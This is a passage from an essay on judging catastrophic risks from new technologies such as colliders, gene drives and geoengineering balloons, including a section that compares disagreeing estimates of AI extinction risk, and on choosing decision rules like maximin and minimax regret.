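The largest total is nearly a million times the smallest, so anyone who uses the formula has to defend the inputs.

Error rates in published research and hospitals give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious errors don't always lead to a retraction, so the true rate could be higher. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

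These error rates don't apply neatly to a collider, because retractions include fraud, doctors calculate doses in a hurry, and a rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion. The formula requires the rate of errors big enough to make a safety argument worthless, which no one has counted. One in a thousand seems a reasonable guess for a careful argument in physics, but is probably a little low for an argument about ecology.

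It helps to ask separately whether the theory, the model and the calculation are good enough. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because physics did not yet include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. A model based on a good theory can still fail if it leaves out something that matters, and a calculation can fail because of a simple mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Independent teams can catch calculation mistakes by repeating the work, but if they all rely on the same physics, their agreement is little evidence that the physics is right.

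The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Discovering a flaw removes one reason for thinking the technology safe, but it isn't evidence of danger. The decision-maker then has to rely on what else she knows, such as how many unlikely things would have to be true for the harm to occur, and whether a separate argument still stands. For the atmosphere, Bethe's comparison with stars would have survived a flaw in Teller's energy calculation. The safety case for CERN also has several layers. Physicists expect small black holes to evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge that would let ordinary matter stop them. If that is wrong too, dense stars would already have captured such holes from cosmic rays and died much younger than the stars astronomers observe. If each of three independent layers had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of all three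 failing would be 1 in a million. But it is difficult to check that the layers are independent, because the same group of physicists wrote all three.

Ord and colleagues weren't satisfied by this. They supposed, for illustration, that a collider's benefits might justify up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million to stay within that limit. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantial argument that it was that low. They asked for more work on the safety case.

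That demand is fair, but it rests on the lack of an argument for a low number, and there is no argument for a high one either. Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, doubt about the report is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value would be higher. They also limit the method to exclude fears like the one that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but no known mechanism links the two, and *not* dropping it seems equally likely to be fatal. The second half of the formula therefore has little force unless a fear comes with a plausible mechanism. Strangelets had one, at least in theory, and a gene drive that crosses a border certainly does.

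### What a clean record proves

With enough past trials, a decision-maker can rely less on arguments about mechanisms. Suppose a technology has a fixed chance *p* of causing disaster each time someone uses it, and *n* independent uses have all gone well. The chance of *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* such uses, she can say with 95% confidence that *p* is no more than about 3/*n*.

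The American space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. Three divided by 24 is one in eight, so the record alone could not rule out a risk of about 12% per flight. Some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, but they would have needed about 300,000 flights without losing a crew to support that figure from the flight record. The shuttle programme eventually lost two crews in 135 flights.

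The rule of three applies only if past trials are independent and resemble the next case. The more than 2,000 nuclear bombs that countries have exploded don't meet these conditions, so they don't justify a bound of about 0.15% on the chance of igniting the air. If one bomb of a given size cannot ignite the air, neither can another like it, and a thousand small bombs are poor evidence about a much larger one. The Soviet test of 50 megatons in 1961 was better evidence on this point than all the smaller explosions. Similarly, even a hundred harmless releases of a gene drive on islands would be weak evidence about a release on a continent.

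The Moon has a much longer record, but it is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent accepts that if Brookhaven's collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster at the collider. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would fall to about one, on the most cautious of the safety report's assumptions, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of having escaped. Its survival would not be surprising, even though that level of risk to 6.5 billion people amounts to 650,000 expected deaths. The rule of three gives a similar result, since 10,000 trials without a disaster only limit the risk to about 3 in 10,000.

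Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also describes how the safety reviewers weakened their claims. They first said that theory firmly excluded a disaster and that the Moon's survival added very large safety margins. In a later version, they acknowledged that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate every bound drawn from observation, and they declined to say what risk was acceptable. The theoretical case against strangelets remained strong, but the observations gave it less independent support than the reviewers first claimed.

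A clean record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. If a hazard had a 50% chance of killing everyone on a planet each century, about one planet in a thousand would still have people after ten centuries. Those people would see ten centuries without a catastrophe and conclude, using the rule of three, that the risk is below 30% per century, when it is 50%. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that for this reason earlier estimates based on the Earth's survival gave a false sense of security. The Brookhaven collider had by then been running for five years.

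Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the estimate with something observers can learn without the same bias, which is how late the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the repair contains a fundamental error, and that the Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate. It objects in particular that the argument doesn't fit most of the catastrophes they discuss. So the correction to a flawed argument may be flawed too, which supports the general point of the formula, though not any particular number for it.

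The bias doesn't affect every record. If strangelets or black holes were destroying distant stars, astronomers could still be here to notice. Gene drives in mosquitoes have no record yet, but the bias would hardly affect it, because people would survive a failed drive and could count the damage.

### How confident and frightened people get it wrong

Experts have to supply the missing numbers, and researchers have measured how well experts judge their own errors. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) compared past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light, and their stated margins of error, with later values from better instruments. The real errors were consistently larger than the stated margins implied. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take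 4. The modern value is more than 16 kilometres per second higher.

These were able people measuring something that exists and that others would measure again. Later measurements can't correct a safety panel's estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened, so there is little reason to expect its margins of error to be better. The finding shows that margins were too narrow, but it doesn't show that every estimate of danger is too low, since Birge could as easily have been wrong in the other direction.

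Fear also produces errors, and one source of them is memory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) read people a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners said the sex with the famous names was more numerous, although it was the smaller group. People had judged frequency by how easily examples came to mind, a habit Tversky and Kahneman called availability. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found something similar when they asked Americans how many people died each year from each of 41 causes. The typical respondent thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many.

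Availability can make a harm that has never happened seem either less likely or more likely than it is. An official may dismiss the idea of the atmosphere catching fire as absurd because nobody remembers it happening. But a vivid story can make it seem likely, as a memory would. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* gave the old fear a new audience in 2023, though it added no evidence that a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that a nuclear bomb cannot reach the temperatures required.

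People may also know the odds and ignore them. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. The odds had much less effect on people who imagined a shock than on those who faced a cash loss. Sunstein calls this disregard for the odds probability neglect. The payments were hypothetical and the shock was minor, so the experiment doesn't show how a health ministry would reason about ecological collapse. It does suggest a check. An official about to refuse a release at odds of 1 in 100 can ask whether she would still refuse at 1 in 100,000. If her answer never changes, whatever the odds, the estimate isn't affecting her decision.

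Always raising the estimate to correct for these problems would be a mistake, as would always lowering it. Hans Jonas's advice to give more weight to the gloomy forecast is a rule about how to act, and a person can follow it without pretending that the gloomy forecast is more accurate than a hopeful one.

### When the estimates disagree: catastrophe from AI

There are many estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence, and they differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants had months to debate and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning, but few changed their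 minds. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The same month Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI would almost certainly cause human extinction.

Part of the spread arises because these people answered different questions. Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction and has no date. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what would follow if someone built a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, so a person who agrees with them could still give a low overall figure if they expect nobody to build one this century. Only the two tournament medians can fairly be compared, and one is still eight times the other.

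*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that such rough numbers are still usable. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. That is true, but the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, which is better evidence than anyone has about extinction. The same work dismisses the objection that a tiny probability of a vast harm could justify forbidding anything, since the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The claimed chances are high, but that doesn't make them well supported.

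Track records help a little in judging these estimates. Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the lower estimate of extinction only somewhat less, since a person can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

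The flawed-argument formula lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. Suppose someone has an argument that makes disaster 95% likely, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that the argument is flawed, and without it she would say 10%. Her overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 78%.

A decision-maker can sometimes choose without settling who is right, by working out how high the probability must be before her decision changes. Suppose that a safety rule would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth but delay medical advances that would have saved a million people. With 8 billion people alive, the rule would prevent about 3 million expected deaths on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and 24 million on the experts' estimate of 3%. If she goes by expected deaths, she should adopt the rule whichever group she believes.

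If the delay would cause 10 million deaths, the disagreement affects the decision, and averaging the two estimates doesn't settle it. Their ordinary average is 1.69%, at which the rule prevents 13.5 million deaths and is worth having. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining probabilities because one high figure doesn't dominate it, is about 1.07%. At that level the rule prevents 8.5 million deaths and isn't worth having. The ordinary average is right if she thinks each group is equally likely to have the correct number, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability. But with the estimates so close to the break-even point, she would do better to find out which facts the two groups disagree about and whether anyone can check them before she has to decide.

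## Deciding whether hubris is a reason for restraint in itself

Experts tend to be too sure of their estimates, and a decision-maker can allow for this by widening the margin of error. A wider margin would not satisfy many of the people who accuse a developer of hubris, because they think something is wrong with the attempt itself. A health ministry that faces this accusation at a public hearing has to find out what the speaker means.

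### Four complaints that share a word

Four people at a hearing on the gene-drive mosquito might all say "hubris" and mean different things. One might mean that the scientists have misjudged the odds of ecological harm. Another might mean that the scientists couldn't stop the drive if it went wrong, even if they say they could reverse it. A third might find the wish to redesign a wild species ugly in itself because it shows a craving for mastery. The fourth might think the act isn't ours to perform, because decisions about which species exist belong to God, to nature or to nobody.

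To tell these complaints apart, suppose everyone rightly trusts a guarantee that the release will do no damage. The complaints about odds and control would lapse, because both are predictions of damage, so they belong in the estimate of harm. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the drive does serious harm. If an attempt to reverse it would fail nine times in ten, the chance of lasting harm is 9 in 1,000. A developer who thinks reversal would fail only one time in ten will put that chance at 1 in 1,000. The two estimates differ only because of the disagreement about control.

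The guarantee would somewhat weaken the complaint about mastery, since one reason to worry about people who crave mastery is that they take bigger risks. But a person could still dislike the craving itself, and the guarantee would not affect the belief that the act is a trespass.

Some evidence suggests that many people hold views of these last two kinds. Kirkham (2006), in *‘Playing God’ and ‘Vexing Nature’*, cites a British survey from the 1980s on new methods of food production. In it, 70% of respondents thought genetic engineering morally wrong and 62% thought it unnatural, but only 27% thought it frightening. People may not know their own motives, and few respondents can have known much about genetic engineering at the time. Still, fear of harm doesn't seem to have been their only reason for objecting.

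### Hans Jonas and the duty to imagine the worst

Jonas made the most ambitious argument for restraint in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). Scholars generally treat the book as the philosophical foundation of the precautionary principle.

He began by arguing that older moral rules dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and could leave nature out because nothing people did seemed able to damage it permanently. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, and its effects accumulate before anyone can reverse them. Like Ewald, he thought that our power had outrun our knowledge, and he wanted a rule for acting while that gap lasts. His rule, as quoted in Claremont Review of Books, is that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" on an action. His preference for the gloomy forecast applies to stakes of that size.

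The "heuristics of fear" is Jonas's method for finding out what is at stake. He thought we often learn what we value only when we picture losing it, so we have a duty to picture the distant effects of a technology and a second duty to let the picture frighten us. The second duty is odd. Ferguson, in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child not to fear monsters under the bed, meaning that the fear doesn't fit the facts. Jonas instead wanted people to work up a fear they don't spontaneously feel, on behalf of people who don't yet exist.

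Harris and Holm (2002) object in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* that giving extra weight to evidence of danger makes beliefs less accurate. This is a strong objection to one way of following his advice, but it applies only to a rule about what to believe, which they distinguish from a rule about what to do. They were themselves criticizing Walter Glannon, a philosopher who had urged a pause before people lengthen the human lifespan.

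Counting alarming evidence twice can greatly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose an official starts with a 1% estimate that a gene drive will do grave harm, then reads five studies that suggest danger and five equally reliable studies that suggest safety. If each study suggesting danger should double the odds of harm and each suggesting safety should halve them, the studies cancel and her estimate should stay at 1%. If she counts every alarming study twice, the odds rise by a factor of 32 and her estimate goes to 24%. With ten studies on each side, it goes to 91%. Her estimate would keep rising as she read more, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

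But Harris and Holm allow people to demand more evidence before they act, or to build in a safety factor. An official can believe that the chance of harm is 1% and refuse anything above 0.1%. The objection doesn't defeat Jonas's rule if it is read as a rule about how to act, but the rule applies to far fewer cases than his admirers sometimes suppose. A malaria project doesn't obviously threaten humanity's existence. The Claremont Review of Books describes Jonas's opponent as someone who wants to improve the human lot at all costs, and a ministry that wants fewer children to die of malaria is not a clear example.

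A further problem with Jonas's use of fear is that it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. According to the introduction to a symposium paper by Jonas, in *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be "a Cassandra in reverse", whose warnings people would believe and so prevent from coming true. That hope is honourable, but a forecaster who shares it may say 30% because he thinks 3% would move nobody. The official who has to weigh his forecast against malaria deaths is then using a false number, and if she heeds him, she may never discover that it was false.

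### What "playing God" adds

The phrase "playing God" can express any of the four complaints, and philosophers disagree about whether it adds anything to them. John Weckert thinks it doesn't. Mizrahi's *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* quotes him as taking the phrase to mean extending our control to matters that we lack the knowledge or capacity to decide competently. On that reading, the objection rests entirely on bad consequences, which a cost-benefit analysis or a precautionary principle already covers, so Weckert concludes that the phrase is redundant from a secular point of view.

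Mizrahi tries to defend the objection that using some technologies amounts to playing God. To play God, he says, is to pretend to be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. He therefore asks whether a technology could get out of control, whether it could have unforeseen consequences and whether people could misuse it. He argues that each yes strengthens the case for waiting until people better understand what could go wrong. He says this is not an argument from consequences because it compares human beings with the concept of God.

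I doubt that this denial can stand, since every one of his questions is about something bad that might happen.

Weckert seems to be right about the substance. The word "could" also makes the questions too broad. A kitchen knife could be misused, and aspirin had effects nobody foresaw, so the answer to at least one question is yes for almost any invention. The questions are more useful for sorting problems. As Mizrahi points out, if misuse is the only worry, the remedy is law and policing, and more safety engineering won't help.

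His account is also biased toward inaction, because he follows common usage in holding that people who let nature take its course aren't playing God. A minister who releases a gene drive might therefore be guilty of playing God, but one who withholds a working gene drive while people die of malaria never could be.

Kirkham takes people who say "that's unnatural" to be asking what sort of person would want to do such a thing. The vice she has in mind is the Greek one of *hubris*, or not knowing one's place. This explains why a good outcome doesn't answer the charge, since someone can play God without causing harm. Her reading fits some cases better than others. Simons, in *Playing God*, objects that people who call a technology unnatural seem to be talking about the technology, and may know nothing about its inventor. A vain surgeon may also save more lives than a humble one. But a developer's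 character does affect how far anyone should trust his account of the risks.

The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin put virtue to more practical use in 2009, when he proposed a version of the precautionary principle that requires doing what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances. He had already defended the principle against Harris and Holm in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006), and Holm had answered in *Reply to Sandin* that it still leads to paralysis. The 2009 version is harder to accuse of paralysis, because a cautious person crosses roads and takes medicine. If caution is a virtue in Aristotle's sense, it lies between recklessness and timidity, so a frightened regulator violates the rule as well as a careless one. But the rule describes a good decision-maker more than it guides her decisions, because nobody can say what a cautious agent would do about the mosquito without first estimating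 the harms of release and delay.

Simons interprets the accusation of "playing God" in the way that depends least on an estimate of harm. Societies depend on sharp lines between the living and the dead, persons and things, the natural and the artificial, but in reality there are no sharp boundaries between them. Medicine has found no exact instant of death, for example, but the law requires one before a family can hold a funeral. More data won't settle where such lines should be drawn, and their authority has traditionally come from religion. On this view, the accusers are protesting that scientists have taken it on themselves to redraw one.

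This explains why a guarantee of safety doesn't reassure some people, but it doesn't show that their belief is right. Kirkham notes that people have used the line between natural and unnatural to justify mistreating homosexuals. Simons says such lines can change, though more often through stories and experiences than through argument, and he suggests that scientists could tell better stories about their work. Regulators should be wary of that advice, because a developer who stops talking about "Creation 2.0" and starts talking about cooperation with nature may calm the public without changing the organism.

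### A balloon over Sweden

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, drew several of these complaints. Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted to learn how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere, in case anyone ever used them to cool the planet. Their balloon would have released no more than about two kilograms of material. The Keutsch Group wrote that the experiment would create "a small controlled volume" of altered air, which they hoped to observe for more than 24 hours.

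They never reached that stage. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing particles. As The Harvard Crimson reported, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in Scandinavia.

It would be hard to argue that a balloon carrying no particles would damage the climate, so the objections were about where the research might lead. In its letter, the Saami Council warned of catastrophic effects if someone sprayed particles on a large scale and then lost control of the programme. It also warned of weaker efforts to cut emissions. These are complaints about odds and political control. The council also complained that the planners had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or the Swedish authorities. This resembles the charge of trespass,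 except that the objection is to Harvard in particular performing the act, at least without asking.

The HOME! Alliance (2024), a group of environmental campaigners, also feared that the project would help make solar geoengineering respectable. Its full name, Hands Off Mother Earth!, suggests that some members would object no matter how the particles behaved. ETC Group (2024), another opponent, called it "crucial" to stop open-air experiments because several countries were becoming interested in the technology.

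The complaint about mastery came mostly from writers on climate engineering in general. Hartman, in *Climate Engineering and the Playing God Critique*, quotes the Australian author Clive Hamilton, who argues that people who play God enter a domain of control "beyond their rightful place" and that aspiring to such powers invites calamity. Only the second argument depends on how likely calamity is. Hartman suspects that anyone eager to engineer the climate lacks the modesty the job would need. She also quotes Keith, one of the experiment's founders, who conceded that a managed climate would mean "the end of wildness", or at least of our idea of it. He still thought the loss might be worth bearing.

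The researchers answered some of these complaints better than others. They had a good answer to fears about the experiment itself, which was that it would affect only a small volume of air. They conceded the complaint about consultation, and the Keutsch Group backed suspending Swedish flights until the public there, including Indigenous people, had had a proper say. They had no measurement to offer anyone who thought the sky was off limits, and no balloon flight could have shown whether governments would later use the method wisely.

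In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Shaw and Stock announced for Harvard in March 2024 that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment. His team had suspended work on it in August 2023. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, blames opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents for the failure to run field tests. Keutsch told a reporter, in remarks published in Scientific American, that it was time for "other innovative research avenues" and that he had learned important lessons about governance and engagement. Both accounts may be true. Harvard's research on solar geoengineering continues.

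Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy at Harvard, had suggested a better way to begin. In a 2003 article she called for "technologies of humility", methods that help officials face what their models leave out. She wanted officials to ask what a project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know. Asking what SCoPEx was for would have exposed the real dispute early, because Keith and Keutsch saw it as a measurement and their opponents as the first step towards deployment. Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019, but ETC Group had opposed the project since 2015. Members of that committee later argued, in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024), that standard rules set in advance could reduce such tensions.

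Harris and Holm warn that if a threat of harm is enough reason to forbid large trials, it will be enough to forbid the small trials that would show whether the threat is real, and then the laboratory work that comes before them. The Kiruna case also supports this warning, since the prohibition there extended to a balloon with nothing to release.

### Overconfidence about what a ban will cost

Defenders of new technology can accuse its opponents of hubris too. Someone who forbids a gene drive must think he knows roughly what people will lose from the ban, yet he cannot predict the future any better than the scientists he distrusts. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar complaint in general terms in his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, where he warned planners against acting as if they had information that no single mind can hold. The environmental writer Mark Lynas applies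 the idea to the climate, and Hartman quotes his view that "false humility is a more urgent danger than hubris".

The estimate that a five-year delay in Uganda would lead to 14,600 deaths shows how little a planner knows, because it is based on the assumption that a gene drive would prevent half of the country's malaria deaths. If the drive prevented a tenth of them, the delay would lead to about 2,900 deaths, and if it prevented nine-tenths, about 26,300. These figures also leave out anything else that researchers might have learned from the release.

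It is fair to accuse supporters of a ban of hubris, since they don't know how much would be lost under it. But their ignorance doesn't show that the loss would be large, and enthusiasts who are sure of great benefits are guessing too. It is also usually easier to lift a mistaken ban than to stop a self-sustaining gene drive.

A second reply is that people have condemned most useful inventions as hubris. Kirkham reports that Tertullian, an early Christian writer, thought it sinful to dye cloth, though not to weave it, and that seventeenth-century Puritans condemned some of the gardener's arts as a perversion of nature. In 1722 the English clergyman Edmund Massey preached that inoculation against smallpox was sinful. In the Boston epidemic the year before, smallpox had killed about 14% of those who caught it naturally and about 2% of those whom the doctor Zabdiel Boylston inoculated.

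Such a list can't prove that the charge is always wrong, because people remember the inventions that succeeded. To learn whether it is a useful warning, one would have to know how often critics also raised it against technologies that did great harm. If they raised it against nine in ten of the good ones and nine in ten of the bad ones, it would not help an official tell them apart. It may well mislead officials, because hardly anyone accused the makers of asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons of playing God. Most people saw both as dull industrial materials. The charge seems to depend more on how strange a technology seems than on how dangerous it is, and technologies can stop seeming strange over time, as grafted fruit trees have.

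### What the charge may change

Complaints that experts misjudge the odds or their control over a technology can justify changing the margin for error, but only once and only by as much as the evidence of past errors supports. Suppose a committee has already raised its estimate of the chance of grave harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 to allow for flaws in its reasoning. If an official accepts the higher figure and finds it tolerable, but still refuses approval "because experts are overconfident", she has counted the same doubt twice. If she thinks the allowance was too small, she should say what it ought to be.

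If a developer seems to be in love with his own power, other people should check his safety case and have the authority to stop him. But the complaint that he seeks mastery is a poor reason to change the decision about the project itself, because a gene drive will have the same effects in the wild whatever the motives of the person who releases it.

The belief that an act isn't ours to perform is the hardest to weigh. It gives people who hold it a claim to be heard before the plans are fixed, an opportunity the Saami didn't get. It can reasonably decide the matter when those who hold it also bear the consequences of refusing, as when a patient declines a treatment on religious grounds. It has much less authority when the consequences fall on a child with malaria whose parents don't share it. Jonas's ban on staking the existence of humanity might also settle a decision, but because of the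 size of the stake, which would matter just as much if the decision-maker weren't arrogant at all.

Confident people make the mistake of treating every objection as a misunderstanding of the science and answering it with more data. Frightened people more often present their unease as a probability, because officials listen to probabilities. A government that refuses a gene drive because it thinks no one has the right to eliminate a species should give that reason openly and state how many deaths it expects to result from the refusal.

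## Choosing a rule for the decision

Two officials can agree on every fact about a technology, including the chance that it is dangerous, and still make opposite choices because they follow different rules. One multiplies each loss by its probability, while the other considers only the worst possible outcome. Applying the rules to the same numbers is the easiest way to see how they differ.

### Three rules on one table

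Suppose a ministry can release a technology, hold it back or run a contained trial. Each unit in the table stands for 100 lives, so a release would save 10,000 people if the technology is benign and kill a million if it is dangerous. If a trial goes well, the ministry fully releases the technology later, but some people die because of the delay. If the technology is dangerous, the trial kills 5,000 people before officials stop it. Holding the technology back changes nothing, so it counts as zero.

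| | If benign | If dangerous | Expected value at a 0.5% chance of danger | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −10,000 | 49.5 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Contained trial | +80 | −50 | 79.35 | −50 | 50 |

The expected value of release is 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000, or 49.5. The trial's expected value is higher, at 79.35, because it gives up a fifth of the benefit but avoids nearly all of the loss. Under maximin, the ministry compares only the worst outcomes and holds back, since zero is better than −50 or −10,000. It needs no probabilities or numerical values, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

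Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between what it yields and the best that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the technology is benign, the best result is 100, so the regret is 100 for holding back and 20 for the trial. If it is dangerous, the best result is zero, so the regret is 10,000 for release and 50 for the trial. The trial's largest regret, 50, is the smallest of the three, so the trial is chosen again, this time without using probabilities.

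The choice depends heavily on whether a trial is among the options considered. If the only options are release and a ban, expected value favours release until the chance of danger passes about 1%, while maximin and minimax regret both favour a ban. If a trial is also an option, expected value favours immediate release only when the chance of danger is below about 0.2%. At an estimated 0.5%, therefore, expected value favours release over a ban but a trial over immediate release.

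It also matters whether the trial is contained. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping from the trial and doing the full damage. The trial's expected value falls only from 79.35 to 78.85, but its worst outcome is now −10,000 and its largest regret 10,000, so minimax regret now favors holding back. This table is more realistic for a self-sustaining gene drive, which a few escaped mosquitoes could start.

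The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a case in 1997 in which maximin and minimax regret conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the chemical will save the lake, some that the lake will recover anyway, and some that it will die anyway. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water as −5. If the lake dies despite the treatment, the total is −17, whereas the worst total from doing nothing is −12, so under maximin the officials do nothing. But if they do nothing and the chemical would have worked, their regret is 7, while their regret from treating the lake is at most 5. Under minimax regret, they therefore treat it.

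The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule of precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case, which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning. The results can be odd, though, since the "precautionary" choice in the lake example is to leave a dying lake untreated.

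Minimax regret has its own fault, because adding an option nobody wants can change the choice among the others. Suppose the ministry's table gains a fourth option, a stockpile of countermeasures worth +200 if the technology is dangerous, because a neighbouring country might release it, and −200 if it is benign. The largest regrets are now 10,200 for release, 250 for the trial, 200 for holding back and 300 for the stockpile. Under this rule, the ministry should now hold back instead of running the trial, even though neither option has changed and it isn't going to buy the stockpile.

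### When to plan for the worst

Maximin on its own is too timid to be a general rule. If the trial could save 100 million people and could at worst kill one, the ministry would still have to hold back. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore defends it only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
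2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A family pays a premium it will probably never recover, because losing the house would be unacceptable and the money saved by going uninsured would matter much less. He thinks most disputes about precaution against climate change are really about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

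With these conditions attached, maximin no longer forbids the contained trial. The trial's worst outcome is −50, which is bad but not unacceptable when a successful trial would save 8,000 people. The conditions also fit the gene drive badly. The second and third together imply that the guaranteed minimum is tolerable, and for Uganda that minimum includes 5,800 malaria deaths a year. A mirror-image bacterium comes much closer to meeting all four conditions. Nobody can put reliable odds on a disaster, the disaster could be enormous, and chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without building a living cell.

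Greg Bognar, another philosopher, objected in 2011 that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary. When no probabilities are available, he would treat all outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected value. In the ministry's table, the expected values are −4,950 for release, 0 for holding back and 15 for the trial, so the ministry would run the trial. If a trial isn't possible, it would hold back, as it would under maximin. Bognar's method also works in cases that don't meet Gardiner's conditions.

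The weakness of this method is that someone has to decide what counts as one outcome. If an official splits "dangerous" into "dangerous to wildlife" and "dangerous to people", each as bad as before, the chance of danger rises from a half to two-thirds. The trial's expected value then falls to about −7, so the ministry should hold back, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology. Hansson calls treating the world as a casino with known odds the "tuxedo fallacy", and Bognar's equal odds seem to be an example.

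Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, defend a rule that doesn't use probabilities. It applies under "extreme uncertainty", when a regulator can say only that the probability of harm lies between zero and one. They argue that it is then rational to prevent the harm if it would be worse than needlessly losing the benefit. If the harm would be a loss of 10,000 and the benefit is worth 100, the regulator holds back. When there are only two options, this is the same calculation as minimax regret.

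The rule is rightly restricted to extreme uncertainty, because it gives the same answer whether the chance of harm is 1 in 3 or 1 in a trillion. But regulators are rarely that uncertain. Someone who knows only that a gene drive spreads by itself, that it targets one group of closely related mosquitoes and that those mosquitoes are probably not a keystone species can already say more about the chance of harm than that it lies between zero and one.

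There is also a moral argument for maximin, based on Rawls's view that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. Catriona McKinnon applies it to climate change. Unnecessary precautions would waste some money, but if people take none and frozen stores of methane escape, the victims could struggle to survive. Because the second outcome would be a much greater injustice, she concludes that people should take precautions even without knowing the odds. Her argument is strong where the people precaution burdens are better off than the people it protects. With malaria it may count against precaution, because the children who would die during a delay are already among the worst off.

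### Rules for catastrophes

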